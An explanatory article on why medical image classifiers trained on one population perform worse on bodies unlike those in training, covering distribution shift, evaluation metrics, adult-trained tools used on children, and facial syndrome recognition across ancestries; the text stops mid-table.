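# How diagnostic image classifiers perform on bodies unlike those they were trained on

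## How differences in anatomy break an image classifier

A diagnostic image classifier is a program that takes a medical image, such as a chest X-ray or a photograph of a skin lesion, and returns a score for a diagnosis. Developers collect images with known diagnoses, and a training procedure derives the classifier's rules from them. The people or animals in that collection are the training population. Bodies differ in size, shape, proportions and internal anatomy (morphological variation), and few collections cover the whole range. A set of scans from an adult hospital, for instance, contains no infants.

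The same problem affects segmentation models, which mark the pixels that belong to an organ or a lesion, and measurement models, which return a number such as the width of the heart. Doctors base diagnoses on these outputs, so a badly drawn outline can lead to a wrong diagnosis.

### What training settles and what it leaves open

Most of these programs are neural networks, which turn an image into a score through a long series of calculations with millions of adjustable numbers, called weights. The training procedure compares the score with the known diagnosis and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, repeating this over the whole collection of images many times. Large networks often finish with almost no error on their training images (Jones and Glocker, 2025, *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*). Developers then test the network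 on images they held back, which usually come from the same hospitals and the same sort of patient.

All of this measures error only on the available images. A simple model might have one input, the width of the heart, and training examples between 10 and 15 centimetres. A straight line could fit those examples well, but so could a curve that matches the line in that range and turns sharply upwards below it. Both would have the same training error, yet they would give different answers at 7 centimetres. A real image has many thousands of pixels instead of one measurement, so far more rules can agree on the training population and disagree elsewhere. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) states that there are no guarantees about performance on kinds of variation that the training data lack.

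In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) built ten models to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The models shared a design and a set of training images, and differed only in the random numbers used to start fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller set of new images. The ten performed similarly on 3,712 ordinary test images, but on 287 images from a type of camera absent from training, their accuracy varied more than the smaller sample would easily explain (p = 0.007).

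D'Amour and colleagues also ran a test that bears more directly on differences between bodies than their camera test does. They took ten models for skin conditions and compared their accuracy within each skin type. For one of the darker types, with 798 images, the models differed by more than chance readily accounts for (p = 0.03). For a lighter type, with 437 images, sampling noise was enough to explain the spread. The skin results are weaker evidence than the retinal ones, and the team treats them as exploratory.

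There is little evidence that an unfamiliar body will produce an undecided score, which would let a doctor take over. Ferrante and Echeveste (2024), in *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications*, warn that deep networks can report high certainty while failing systematically on cases unlike their training data. Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger (2023), in *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification*, compared nine ways of scoring a classifier's confidence on four biomedical tasks and found that none reliably caught the errors.

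The measure is the average error rate among the remaining cases as the least confident are discarded one at a time. With the simplest confidence score, it was 0.5% for familiar kinds of skin lesion and 49.3% for kinds withheld from training. The best of the nine methods reduced the latter only to 45.5%. *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs* (2024) likewise challenges the assumption that unfamiliar features in an image lead to uncertain outputs.

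### Distribution shift

This problem is a case of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. P(image) is how often each kind of image occurs. P(diagnosis given image), which a classifier estimates, is the probability of each diagnosis for a particular image.

Covariate shift occurs when only P(image) changes. For example, a clinic may see more heavy patients than the training hospital did, while the probability of each diagnosis given a particular image stays the same. Concept shift occurs when P(diagnosis given image) changes. Abdelsamea, Anyimadu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis*, rank concept shift as the most severe form of shift because the learned mapping from image to diagnosis is wrong in the new setting. They mainly mean changes in diagnostic criteria and guidelines, but differences in anatomy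 can also make the mapping wrong.

Covariate shift has a standard correction, which also shows where correction stops. Developers weight each training image by

w = P(image in use) / P(image in training).

Suppose very heavy patients make up 1% of the training images and 10% of the patients at a new clinic, and that images within each group are otherwise alike. Reweighting the training images to match the clinic's patients gives each heavy patient's image a weight of 10 and every other image a weight of about 0.9. If the training set has no heavy patients, there are no images of them to weight, so only new images can fill the gap.

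### Three ways a body causes an error

**The body looks unlike anything in training.** Castro and colleagues give the example of a model trained mostly on older patients to outline brain tumours. Younger patients' brains differ in size and appearance. The same rule for recognising a tumour may be valid for them, but the network has had few or no images from which to learn how to apply it. This is called covariate shift, and the obvious remedy is to train on more images of younger brains.

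**The same appearance means something different in another body.** On an infant's chest X-ray, a normal thymus (a gland behind the breastbone) can resemble an enlarged heart. Some invented numbers show how much the meaning can move. Let a wide shadow in the middle of the chest appear in 80% of patients with a certain disease, and let 10% of patients have that disease, in group A and group B alike. Among healthy people the shadow appears in 10% of group A but in 50% of group B, where it is often normal anatomy. The probability of disease given the shadow is then

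- group A: 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.09) = 0.47
- group B: 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.45) = 0.15

A classifier trained on group A alone would carry the 0.47 over to group B and raise far too many alarms.

Training on both groups helps to the extent that the rest of the image reveals which group the patient belongs to. Jones and Glocker write the mapping as a weighted sum over groups:

P(diagnosis given image) = Σ P(diagnosis given image and group) × P(group given image).

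If the image clearly shows which group a patient belongs to, the network can apply that group's rule. If the image gives no clue, the network gives every patient a blend of the groups' answers, which is close to the majority's answer when the training data include few members of group B. Images vary widely in how much they reveal about a patient's group. Given one man and one woman, networks trained to tell the sexes apart ranked the pair correctly about 98% of the time from chest X-rays and 64% of the time from retinal photographs.

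Jones and Glocker also tested whether classifiers learn separate rules for different groups. In eleven combinations of dataset and patient trait, they relabelled a quarter of the diseased patients in one group as healthy and trained classifiers on the result. Where the two groups were hard to tell apart, accuracy did not fall significantly, because the classifier could learn the right rule for both from the correctly labelled group. Where the groups were easy to tell apart, accuracy fell, mostly in the mislabelled group. So a classifier can learn a separate rule for a recognisable body type, but only if its training images include that body type.

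**Some bodies are harder to image.** Fat weakens an ultrasound beam, for example, so a heavy patient's scan may show less of the organ underneath. Castro and colleagues treat every image as an imperfect measurement of the anatomy behind it, and here the measurement has lost information. Training on more such scans may teach a network to make better use of them, but it cannot recover what the scan didn't capture. A gap in performance may therefore remain even when the training set is perfectly balanced. *No Fair Lunch* (Jones, Castro and colleagues, 2023) makes a related point about diseases that look different in different groups. Such a disease may not be equally predictable in every group, so a performance gap alone is a poor measure of bias in the algorithm.

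These causes can be hard to separate using error rates alone. Suppose a classifier misses more disease in heavy patients. Its training data may have included too few of them, their healthy anatomy may resemble disease in thinner people, their disease may resemble healthy anatomy in thinner people, or their images may be poor. Jones and colleagues stress that different sources of bias can look identical in the data but need different remedies. Telling them apart requires knowing about the patients and how staff made the images.

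### The metrics

A classifier's raw output is a score, often between 0 and 1. The operating threshold is the score above which the output counts as a positive finding. *ESR Essentials* (Klontzas, Groot Lipman and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a score of 0.6, which is positive at a threshold of 0.5 and negative at 0.7.

Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the model flags, so flagging 92 out of 100 gives a sensitivity of 0.92. Specificity is the share of healthy cases that it does not flag, so leaving 180 out of 200 unflagged gives a specificity of 0.90. Raising the threshold for flagging a case generally lowers sensitivity and raises specificity.

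AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises a classifier's performance without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a random diseased case scores above a random healthy one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. If two diseased patients score 0.9 and 0.4, and two healthy patients score 0.5 and 0.2, three of the four diseased-healthy pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75.

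Because AUROC does not depend on the threshold, a group of patients can have a respectable AUROC even when the threshold is badly placed for them. If a group's images are slightly fainter, for example, all four scores might fall by 0.1. Their order would not change, so the AUROC would still be 0.75. But at a threshold of 0.35, the model would flag only one of the two diseased patients instead of both, so sensitivity would fall from 1 to 0.5.

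The share of a model's alarms that are false also depends on how common the disease is in a group, even if the model separates sick from healthy equally well in every group. Klontzas and colleagues describe a tool for finding blood clots in the lungs with a sensitivity of 0.94 and a specificity of 0.95. With those figures, 63% of its alarms are false when 3% of patients have a clot, but only about 5% are false when half of them do.

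For segmentation the usual metric is the Dice score, the overlap between the model's outline and an expert's:

Dice = 2 × shared pixels / (model's pixels + expert's pixels).

If each outline covers 100 pixels and they share 80, the Dice score is 160/200, or 0.80. Ferrante and Echeveste caution that Dice runs lower for small structures, which makes comparisons between children and adults unreliable. If a model misses a rim one pixel wide around a square organ, Dice is 0.95 when the organ is 40 pixels across but 0.78 when it is 10 pixels across. Before concluding that a model outlines children's organs worse, one would want a second metric, such as the distance between the two boundaries, which Klontzas and colleagues recommend reporting alongside Dice.

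### How an average hides a subgroup

A subgroup is a part of the patient population that shares some trait, such as an age under 2 years. Take 1,000 patients with a disease, of whom 95% have a build that was common in training and 5% do not. The classifier has a sensitivity of 0.92 in the large group and 0.60 in the small one. Overall sensitivity is

0.95 × 0.92 + 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.874 + 0.030 = 0.904.

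The model misses 8% of cases in the large group and 40% in the small one, but the small group lowers overall sensitivity by only 0.016. Even if the model missed every case in the small group, overall sensitivity would be 0.874, which many readers would still call good.

A change of 0.016 is also easy to attribute to chance. Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, collected results from studies that retrained the same medical imaging models from different random starts. Dice and AUROC varied between runs with standard deviations of 0.002 to 0.024. Sensitivity is a different metric, so the comparison is rough, but a failure confined to one patient in twenty could plausibly be mistaken for ordinary variation between training runs.

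*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2019) reports performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subsets that the labels did not distinguish. *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025) offers evidence that algorithms can find some such subsets without labels, though validating the results remains difficult.

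Hospitals record age, sex, race and sometimes ancestry far more often than the shape of an organ, so researchers often use these characteristics as stand-ins for anatomy. They are imperfect stand-ins, since two women of the same age can differ widely in weight and breast density. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) also points out that clinically important failures do not always correspond to the information developers have.

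The cases below cover adult-trained tools used on children, genetic syndromes identified from faces, bone age, fat around the heart, chest X-rays of women and men, very lean and very heavy patients, and dogs' hearts.

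## Tools trained on adults and used on children

Most diagnostic imaging software learns from adult images, and doctors who treat children have few alternatives to it. *Performance of adult-trained artificial intelligence models in paediatric imaging* (Laborie, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies that ran such software on children without retraining it. The reviewers screened 5,642 abstracts and kept 20 studies, covering X-ray, CT, MRI, ultrasound and bone-density scans. They excluded software built for children, which includes most bone-age software. All but two studies reported worse results in children than in adults, and children aged 2 or under had the worst results across all types of task.

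The review's evidence is limited because some studies share data. It counts 16 separate groups of children, but two pneumonia studies used the same 5,856 X-rays from a hospital in Guangzhou, and two CT studies drew on the same public collection of 359 scans. One of the supposed losses in performance is also hard to interpret as a loss, because an adult-trained program for outlining brain regions had a higher Dice score on young children (0.82) than on a set of adults (0.715).

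Many of the comparisons are also weak because the adult figure comes from the developer or an earlier publication, while the children's images come from a different hospital with different machines. As Laborie and colleagues note, the vast majority of models lose accuracy on images from elsewhere, so some of the gap between adults and children may be due to the change of hospital. Comparing younger and older children at the same hospital gives better evidence.

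### How a small child's body differs

On a chest X-ray, an infant's lungs look roughly triangular, the diaphragm sits high and the heart takes up more of the chest than an adult's does. Radiologists judge heart size by dividing the heart's width by the chest's width, and a normal result is under 50% in an adult and under 60% in a newborn. An infant's thymus also adds a shadow next to the heart. Small children move, and they cannot hold their breath on request, so their lungs contain less air and look hazier, which can resemble disease.

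Children's anatomy differs from adults' in more than size, so shrinking adult images to a child's size would not solve the problem. Kirscher (2025) compares a two-year-old's prostate of 3 cubic centimetres with an adult's, scaled down from 30 cubic centimetres to the same volume, and the two differ in shape. The amount of fat separating the abdominal organs also differs between children and adults, according to a study at Cincinnati Children's Hospital reported by the radiology news site AuntMinnie. On CT, fat is darker than the organs and helps to mark where one ends and the next begins.

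The spine also changes with growth. A child's vertebra is often slightly lower at the front than at the back, a wedge shape that can be a sign of a fracture in an adult. The figures in a review by Laborie and colleagues point mainly to fracture programs missing real fractures, although the review states that the programs often mistake normal wedging for a fracture. In a 2017 study of 137 children, Alqahtani and colleagues found that a semi-automated program measuring each vertebra at six points had a sensitivity of only 18% and a specificity of 97%.

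A more detailed 33-point program later reached a sensitivity of 80% overall but 46% for mild fractures, although its sensitivity in a smaller study by the same group had been 36% to 41%. Mild fractures and normal wedging look alike, so a cut-off strict enough to avoid flagging healthy children will probably miss many real fractures.

### Chest X-ray software

Lunit INSIGHT is a commercial program that scores chest X-rays for several kinds of abnormality. Shin, Son and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence approved for adults*, ran it on 2,273 X-rays of patients aged 18 or under at one South Korean hospital, and treated a paediatric radiologist's reading as correct. Its accuracy was 87.5%, but a program that never flagged anything would have reached 84.7%, because only 347 of the X-rays were abnormal. Sensitivity was 67.2% and specificity 91.1%.

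Many of the false alarms were for enlarged hearts. The program found 18 of the 20 real cases, but only about 12% of its alarms for an enlarged heart were correct. It gave a 3-month-old boy a score of 56 out of 100 for an enlarged heart, well above the threshold of 15, although his heart took up 50% of the chest's width, which is normal at his age. In a 4-month-old girl, it marked a healthy thymus as a lung lesion with a score of 88. Neither score showed doctors that the finding might be wrong.

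Without the heart findings, accuracy rose to 89.5%. Of the 238 X-rays the program still got wrong, 81.5% were of children aged 2 or under. These figures imply an error rate of about 25% for the youngest and about 3% for everyone older. When Shin and colleagues left out the youngest children too, accuracy reached 96.9%, close to the 97% to 99% that the vendor reports for adults.

The 96.9% figure is probably optimistic, because the team decided which ages to exclude after seeing where the errors were, and the radiologist could see the program's output while deciding whether a lesion was there.

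In *Deep learning for pediatric chest x-ray diagnosis*, Agarwal, Rau and colleagues (2025) tested a slightly later version of Lunit INSIGHT on 958 children aged 2 to 14 at another hospital, in Freiburg, Germany. One of the team works for Lunit, though the paper states that the company had no part in the study's design or analysis. AUROC was 0.94, sensitivity 87.5% and specificity 82.3%. Even for lung findings alone, specificity was 84.8%, so the tool did not match the near-adult accuracy it had reached in the older Korean children, where specificity was 97.9%.

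AUROC was lower in children aged 2 to 6 (0.91) than in those aged 7 to 14 (0.96). Sensitivity was similar in the two groups (88.1% and 86.2%), but specificity was 74% in the younger group and 90.3% in the older one. Agarwal and colleagues again suspect the thymus, along with blood vessels that stand out in the lungs of children X-rayed lying down. All the children attended the same hospital, so differences between hospitals cannot explain the gap.

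### Moving the threshold

If the adult threshold is wrong for children, a hospital could change it without retraining the program. Shin, Han and colleagues tried this at the same Korean hospital in *Optimizing adult-oriented artificial intelligence for pediatric chest radiographs by adjusting operating points* (2024). They chose new thresholds using 4,727 X-rays from March to August 2021, then applied them to 2,630 X-rays from the next three months.

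The most worrying result was for pneumothorax, air between the lung and the chest wall that can make the lung collapse. In the first set of X-rays, the program had an AUROC of 0.978 for children aged 2 or under but a sensitivity of only 0.5 at the adult threshold of 15. Lowering the threshold to 3 raised sensitivity to 1.0. In the second set, the same change raised sensitivity only from 0.4 to 0.6. Laborie and colleagues report an increase from 0.5 to 0.6, which combines the starting figure from the first set with the final figure from the second.

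The reported percentages imply that only about eight young children in the first set and about five in the second had a pneumothorax. A threshold chosen to catch all eight may not suit other children. In the second set, the gain from 0.4 to 0.6 amounts to one more child.

The two children the program still missed had scores below 3 out of 100, so catching them would have meant flagging X-rays that the program rated almost certainly clear. The change had already lowered specificity in this age group from 0.997 to 0.969, adding roughly 40 false alarms for the one extra pneumothorax it caught.

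It isn't clear that the children's bodies caused the misses, either. At the adult threshold, all the missed cases in the second set were in children aged 2 or under, but all were also on X-rays taken with a portable machine, with the beam passing from front to back. Staff use portable machines for patients who are too ill or too small to move. There are too few cases to separate the effect of a small chest from the effect of a bedside X-ray.

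Agarwal and colleagues also found that the best threshold for children was 44.5, far above the adult value. Using it raised specificity from 82.3% to 92.4% and lowered sensitivity from 87.5% to 80.0%. Both teams chose the threshold with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity, but Agarwal and colleagues pooled all findings in children over 2, where false alarms were the main problem. The program seems to have no single best threshold for children.

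### Lung nodules

In the review, sensitivity fell most for programs that search CT scans for lung nodules, small spots that can be cancer. Hardie and colleagues (2023) tested two of these programs on 59 children aged 4 to 17 with known or suspected cancer. FlyerScan, which uses image features chosen by its designers, had a sensitivity of 83.9% in adults and 68.4% in children. MONAI, a neural network, fell from 95.5% to 53.1%, so it did better than FlyerScan in adults but worse in children. MONAI may have fallen further because it fitted the adult scans more closely, although a single comparison can't establish that.

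The nodules averaged 5.4 mm across in the children and 11.0 mm in the adults, and Hardie and colleagues attribute the performance gap to this difference in size.

Salman and colleagues (2023) ran a commercial Siemens program for detecting lung nodules on scans of 30 patients aged 12 to 18, whose chests are close to adult proportions. It found only 39% of nodules on scans with 1 mm slices and 26% with 3 mm slices. When the team counted only nodules large enough for the program's stated limits, sensitivity rose to 68% and 49%. The range reported for adults is 68% to 100%, so the 1 mm result is at the bottom of it. Much of the loss therefore seems to come from the nodules being smaller rather than from the chest being built differently, and training on small adult nodules might recover part of it. According to Health Imaging's *AI primed for pulmonary nodule detection in adults*, none of the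 nodule programs then on sale was intended for children.

Radiation dose is another complication, because hospitals try to keep it low for children and a lower dose makes a noisier image. Salman and colleagues simulated doses down to a quarter of the original and saw no significant change, but sensitivity was only 24% to 27% to begin with. Hardie's group later compared real low-dose and standard-dose scans of the same patients. Both of their programs found fewer nodules in the low-dose scans, especially nodules under 5 mm, as AuntMinnie's *Caution needed when using LDCT with CAD systems for kids* reports.

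### Outlines of organs and lungs

Kumar, Yeo and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning Auto-Segmentation Network for Pediatric Computed Tomography Data Sets*, trained three networks of the same kind to outline seven organs on CT. One was trained on adult scans, one on children's scans and one on a mixture, with about 300 scans each. Laborie and colleagues report that the adult-trained network had Dice scores of 0.07 to 0.65 at ages 0 to 2, depending on the organ, compared with 0.80 to 0.92 in adults.

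That range cannot apply to all seven organs, because Kumar and colleagues report that results for the liver and kidneys stayed good at every age. Results for the bladder and spleen were poor, with mean scores below 0.5. The team found no significant difference between scanners, so equipment is a less likely explanation for the failures in infants.

Chatterjee and colleagues (2024) found a milder overall drop with TotalSegmentator, a widely used CT program. Its mean Dice score was 0.81 on 300 adult scans and 0.73 on 359 scans of children. Scores in children were 40% to 49% lower for the adrenal glands, which sit on top of the kidneys, and 30% lower for the duodenum, the first part of the small intestine. Dice scores tend to be lower for small organs, so children's smaller organs may account for part of the drop. Size can't explain all of it, because networks trained on children later outlined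 the same glands far better.

Candemir and colleagues (2015) studied a program that outlines lungs on X-rays by stretching reference outlines of adult lungs to fit each new image. Its Dice score was about 0.95 in adults. The stretching often failed on infants, whose triangular lungs are shaped very differently from adult lungs. The team then adapted the program with lung models for different stages of childhood and tested it on 161 X-rays.

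| Age | Dice with adult lung models | Dice after adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Under 2 years | 0.368 | 0.860 |
| 2 to 10 years | 0.832 | 0.925 |
| 11 to 17 years | 0.938 | 0.945 |

The steady improvement with age is good evidence that anatomy matters here. However, the figure of 0.368 comes from an older technique, and a modern network should not be expected to do as badly. Rajaraman and colleagues (2023) trained neural networks for the same task. In children under 2, networks trained on adult data had Dice scores of 0.64 to 0.88, against 0.93 for the best network trained on children, though that last test included only 11 infants. In older children, networks trained on adult data did just as well as those trained on children.

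### Retraining on children

Adding children's scans to the training data helped in nearly every study that tried it. When Kumar and colleagues did so, the mean Dice score rose above 0.85 for every organ in every age group. Chatterjee and colleagues compared a network trained only on children with an adult network fine-tuned on children. Both improved segmentation of the adrenal glands by 47% to 66% and of the duodenum by 79%, with no significant difference between them.

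Experts at different hospitals draw organ borders differently, so some of that gain may come from a network learning the conventions of the collection it was trained and tested on, rather than anatomy. Results from a second hospital are therefore more convincing. At Cincinnati Children's Hospital, Somasundaram and colleagues trained networks on public datasets, then fine-tuned them on the hospital's own patients. Imaging Technology News (2024) reports that these networks beat both TotalSegmentator and networks trained only on the hospital's children, including on outside data. But in one patient with a large liver tumour, the fine-tuned network had a Dice score of 0.59, compared with 0.80 for TotalSegmentator.

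Fine-tuning a model on children's scans can make it worse for adults. Bermudez and colleagues (2020) took the adult brain program mentioned earlier and fine-tuned it on scans of children aged 2 to 4. Its Dice score rose from 0.82 to 0.90 on children but fell from 0.715 to 0.698 on adults. When they mixed adult scans into the fine-tuning, the program scored 0.89 on children and 0.704 on adults. The adult loss was small either way, and because the study included only 30 children, the difference between the two methods is uncertain. Kumar and colleagues found no significant adult loss from training on a mixture. Their mixed network scored 0.84 to 0.95, compared with 0.80 to 0.95 for the adult-only network.

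Children may also have diseases that are rare in adults, so retraining has to cover these as well as children's anatomy. One example is hepatoblastoma, a liver cancer of early childhood. In *Pediatric Personalized Deep Learning Models for Segmentation of Hepatoblastoma*, a model trained on adults had a Dice score of 0.55 against the experts' consensus outline on CT, while a model trained on 56 children scored 0.86. These scores don't separate the effect of the smaller body from that of the unfamiliar tumour.

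The main obstacle is getting images of children. They make up only about 1% of public medical image data, according to idw's *KI in der Kindermedizin* (2026), a German press release, because privacy rules usually keep children's records inside the hospital. The release describes how a study by Rao and colleagues in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* worked around this for newborns. The team wanted a model to check the position of breathing tubes on X-rays. They had almost 3,000 images from 30 neonatal intensive care units in 20 countries, which never left the hospitals.

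Instead, the model travelled from hospital to hospital, training on the images at each and carrying its updated weights to the next. This resembles federated learning, in which hospitals typically train copies of a model in parallel and a central server combines them. Osaka Metropolitan University describes the same travelling method in a study of breathing tubes in 2,313 adults that involved 23 hospitals in 12 countries.

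In newborns, the adult-trained models misjudged the tube's position by 4.30 cm on average, about the length of a newborn's windpipe. Training at all the hospitals reduced the average error to 0.67 cm. An error of that size can still matter in a windpipe so short, and the average does not show how often the model is badly wrong. A model trained at one hospital after another can also lose some of what it learned at the earlier ones, so each hospital's result is worth checking separately.

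Another option is to train a model for newborns from the start. *NeoCLIP* describes a model built from 20,154 X-rays of 4,629 infants at a neonatal unit in Boston. The model had a higher AUROC than the comparison models on 19 of 20 findings and devices. Its test images came from the same unit as its training images, which probably gave it an advantage over models from elsewhere.

### Where adult models held up

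The review's two exceptions are a program that outlines organs in the head and neck and one that judges thyroid nodules on ultrasound. Chen and colleagues (2024) found no significant difference in the first program's performance between children and adults as long as patients lay in a standard position. In rotated or face-down patients, some organs had Dice scores of 0.0 to 0.1 at any age. Position mattered much more than age, but the study included only 26 children, too few to rule out a modest difference between children and adults.

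Ha and colleagues (2025) tested a program called AI-Thyroid on 128 children in South Korea and the United States. Its AUROC was 0.913 to 0.929, compared with 0.922 to 0.938 in earlier adult studies. Yang and colleagues (2023) got a worse result with a different thyroid program. Its sensitivity in children was 87.5%, about the same as in adults, but its specificity was 36.1%, compared with 52% in adults. The adult figures came from only 99 nodules, so the size of that drop is uncertain.

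Age probably explains part of Ha's result. The patients were 15.5 years old on average, and nearly every other study in the review that compared age groups found that tools performed almost as well on adolescents as on adults. An ultrasound image of a nodule also shows little of the surrounding body, so differences in build are less likely to interfere. But Yang's patients were even older, with a median age of 17.5, so age and a narrow view cannot fully explain the result. AI-Thyroid's developers had already validated it on adults from many hospitals, and that broader validation may have helped.

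In early childhood, the head is closer to its adult size than the chest or abdomen is, which fits Chen's result. The liver and kidneys, which the adult model still worked on in Kumar's infants, are large organs. Adult models may therefore transfer best when the target is large or the patient is nearly grown, although Salman's results on tiny nodules in adolescents show that a nearly grown patient does not guarantee good transfer. Nobody seems to have tested one program on both thyroid nodules and lungs in toddlers and teenagers, which would help separate the effect of target size from that of the patient's maturity.

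### What product labels disclose

Hospitals often cannot get a clear answer about whether a product is suitable for children. Laborie and colleagues cite a 2025 review in which only 4 of 213 regulated radiology products had labels that made this clear. A 2022 count found that 6 of 196 radiology products approved by the US Food and Drug Administration were specifically for children.

Even a paediatric label is weak evidence that an AI device was validated on children. Of 149 AI devices labelled for use in children in 2024, 28 had validation data that included children and 22 had data from adults only. For the other 99, there was no information on whether the validation data included children. The American College of Radiology warned in 2022 that adult-trained triage programs, which decide which scans a radiologist reads first, could push urgent findings in children down the queue. Laborie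 and colleagues found no original study that tested this.

Shin and colleagues report that the version of Lunit INSIGHT they tested in 2022 was intended for patients aged 19 or older. Agarwal and colleagues report that the tool's European certificate now covers patients from age 14.

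## Recognising genetic syndromes from the faces of patients of different ancestry

Children are also the main patients for software that suggests genetic syndromes from a photograph of the face. Between 30% and 40% of genetic disorders give the face a recognisable appearance, according to Hustinx, Kaffiné and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Level Evidence Aggregation for Robust Facial Phenotype Retrieval*. In Down syndrome, for example, the face is often short and wide and the eyes slant upwards. Most of the other disorders are so rare that few doctors have seen a case, and a diagnosis can take years. The software suggests which disorders to consider first, and a genetic test can then confirm or rule out many of them.

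### From a portrait to a list of syndromes

The program doctors use most is Face2Gene, from the company FDNA. *The Approach to a Child with Dysmorphic Features* describes how a doctor uploads a photograph and receives a list of 30 syndromes, each with a bar showing how closely the face matches it. FDNA's network, DeepGestalt, can suggest only the syndromes it was trained on, up to 216 of them, and many disorders have too few photographs to train on.

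GestaltMatcher, from the University of Bonn, avoids this by comparing faces instead of sorting them by disorder. *GestaltMatcher Database* (Lesmann, Hustinx and colleagues, 2024) describes the method. Developers first train a network to distinguish disorders for which they have at least seven patients. They then remove the last layer, which names the disorder, and keep the 512 numbers from the layer before it. These numbers form a vector, which works like a position on a map where similar faces should be close together. The developers run photographs of diagnosed patients through the network and store the resulting vectors as a gallery.

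For a new patient, the software computes a vector u and measures its distance from each gallery vector v:

distance = 1 − (u · v) / (|u| × |v|).

Here u · v means multiplying the matching numbers in u and v and adding the products, and |u| is the length of the vector u. If each vector had two numbers instead of 512, a patient at (3, 4) would be at a distance of 1 − 24/25 = 0.04 from a gallery face at (4, 3), and 1 − 15/25 = 0.40 from one at (5, 0). The software ranks disorders by their nearest gallery face. If the five nearest faces have, in order, disorders A, B, B, C and B, the list begins A, B, C.

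A disorder needs only one diagnosed patient in the gallery to appear on the list, and adding that patient requires no retraining. According to *Validation of 3 Computer-Aided Facial Phenotyping Tools (DeepGestalt, GestaltMatcher, and D-Score)*, GestaltMatcher can return up to 100 suggestions, including very rare syndromes that DeepGestalt doesn't cover. The usual measure is top-1 accuracy, the share of photographs for which the true disorder comes first. Top-5 accuracy is the share for which it is among the first five.

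### Why ancestry matters

As with the infant thymus on a chest X-ray, the same appearance can be normal in one group and a warning sign in another. Upward-slanting eyes are common in healthy people of Asian ancestry, so they are weaker evidence of Down syndrome in Asian patients than in Europeans. The medical literature, which draws mostly on white patients, counts broad nasal tips and thick lips as minor anomalies, but both are common in healthy Africans. *Fostering equity in precision health through diverse 3D facial data* cites a comparison of 206 healthy Chinese adults with 206 healthy white North Americans. The nose was narrower than a quarter of the face's width in 21.8% of the Chinese group and 38.8% of the North American group.

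The facial signs of a syndrome also vary between populations. Noonan syndrome affects the face, heart and growth, and doctors often look for low-set ears and widely spaced eyes. *Objective differential diagnosis of Noonan and Williams–Beuren syndromes in diverse populations* (Porras, Summar and Linguraru, 2021) collected earlier reports of these signs. Low-set ears appeared in 17% of patients in a Senegalese study and 94% of Asian patients in another. The share of patients with widely spaced eyes ranged from 44% in Brazil to 100% in Senegal. Different doctors assessed these patients, so some of the variation may come from how they judged a face.

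Lumaka, Cosemans and colleagues (2017), in *Facial dysmorphism is influenced by ethnic background*, had five African and five European clinicians rate photographs of 127 Congolese patients with intellectual disability. The African clinicians called a face clearly abnormal in 290 of 635 ratings, and the European clinicians did so in 222 of 635. Agreement between the two groups was only fair, with a kappa of 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

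Lumaka and colleagues conclude that the Europeans were less able to recognise abnormal features in African faces. But both groups' ratings correlated almost equally with the number of minor anomalies seen at a physical examination (0.41 and 0.42). The Europeans may have noticed much the same features but used a higher threshold for calling a face abnormal.

### Down syndrome in Congolese and Flemish patients

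The same study tested Face2Gene on 19 Congolese and 20 Flemish patients with Down syndrome, matched for age and sex. A result counted as correct if Down syndrome was among the first ten suggestions. The team then retrained the program on 110 African patients, half of them with Down syndrome, and repeated the test. The table shows how often Down syndrome was in the top ten, with 95% confidence intervals calculated from the counts by Wilson's method.

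| Test group | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 19 Congolese patients with Down syndrome | 7, or 36.8% (19% to 59%) | 18, or 94.7% (75% to 99%) |
| 20 Flemish patients with Down syndrome | 16, or 80% (58% to 92%) | 14, or 70% (48% to 85%) |
| 54 African patients without Down syndrome | 0 (0% to 7%) | 46, or 85.2% (73% to 92%) |

The original gap between Congolese and Flemish patients is probably real, but its size is much less certain. Fisher's exact test on the counts gives a p-value of about 0.01. The Flemish decline after retraining is a difference of two patients and could easily be due to chance.

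The retrained program was probably tested on new faces. Lumaka and colleagues describe the training and test sets separately without stating outright that they share no patients, but the patient counts are consistent with there being no overlap. The team had 75 African patients with Down syndrome, enough for 55 in training and 19 in the test, and 109 without it, exactly enough for 55 and 54.

After retraining, the program recognised Down syndrome in 94.7% of African patients who had it, but it also put Down syndrome in its top ten suggestions for 85.2% of African patients who didn't. The second figure is in the bottom row of the table but not in the paper's abstract. The program had partly learned to suggest Down syndrome for African faces in general. Lumaka and colleagues suspect that it was trained on too few Africans with other syndromes, so it had no good alternatives to suggest.

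Retraining did help the program recognise Down syndrome, though. The paper reports the average of 1 divided by the rank the program gave Down syndrome, which would be 1 if it always came first. That average rose from 0.23 to 0.88 in the Congolese patients with Down syndrome and from 0.02 to 0.42 in those without it. Together with the table, these figures imply that Down syndrome came first for about 16 of the 19 patients who had it and at most 22 of the 54 who did not. So the program could still tell the groups apart, but it gave far too many false alarms for a clinic to rely on it. The test also included no newborns, for whom an early diagnosis matters most.

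### Adding the same number of European or non-European faces

A fairer test of broader training data keeps the number of images fixed and covers many disorders. Lesmann and colleagues ran such a test with the GestaltMatcher Database, which then held 10,980 portraits of 8,346 patients with 581 disorders. Of the patients whose ancestry was recorded, 67% were European, 19% Asian and 7% African.

The team started with about 3,139 images of European patients. They then added about 1,568 images, either of more Europeans or of patients with other ancestries, keeping the mix of disorders the same. They trained a network on each set, repeated the procedure with five random samples, and tested both networks on the same patients. Some of the top-1 accuracy results are below.

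| Ancestry | Average number of test images | European-only training | Diverse training |
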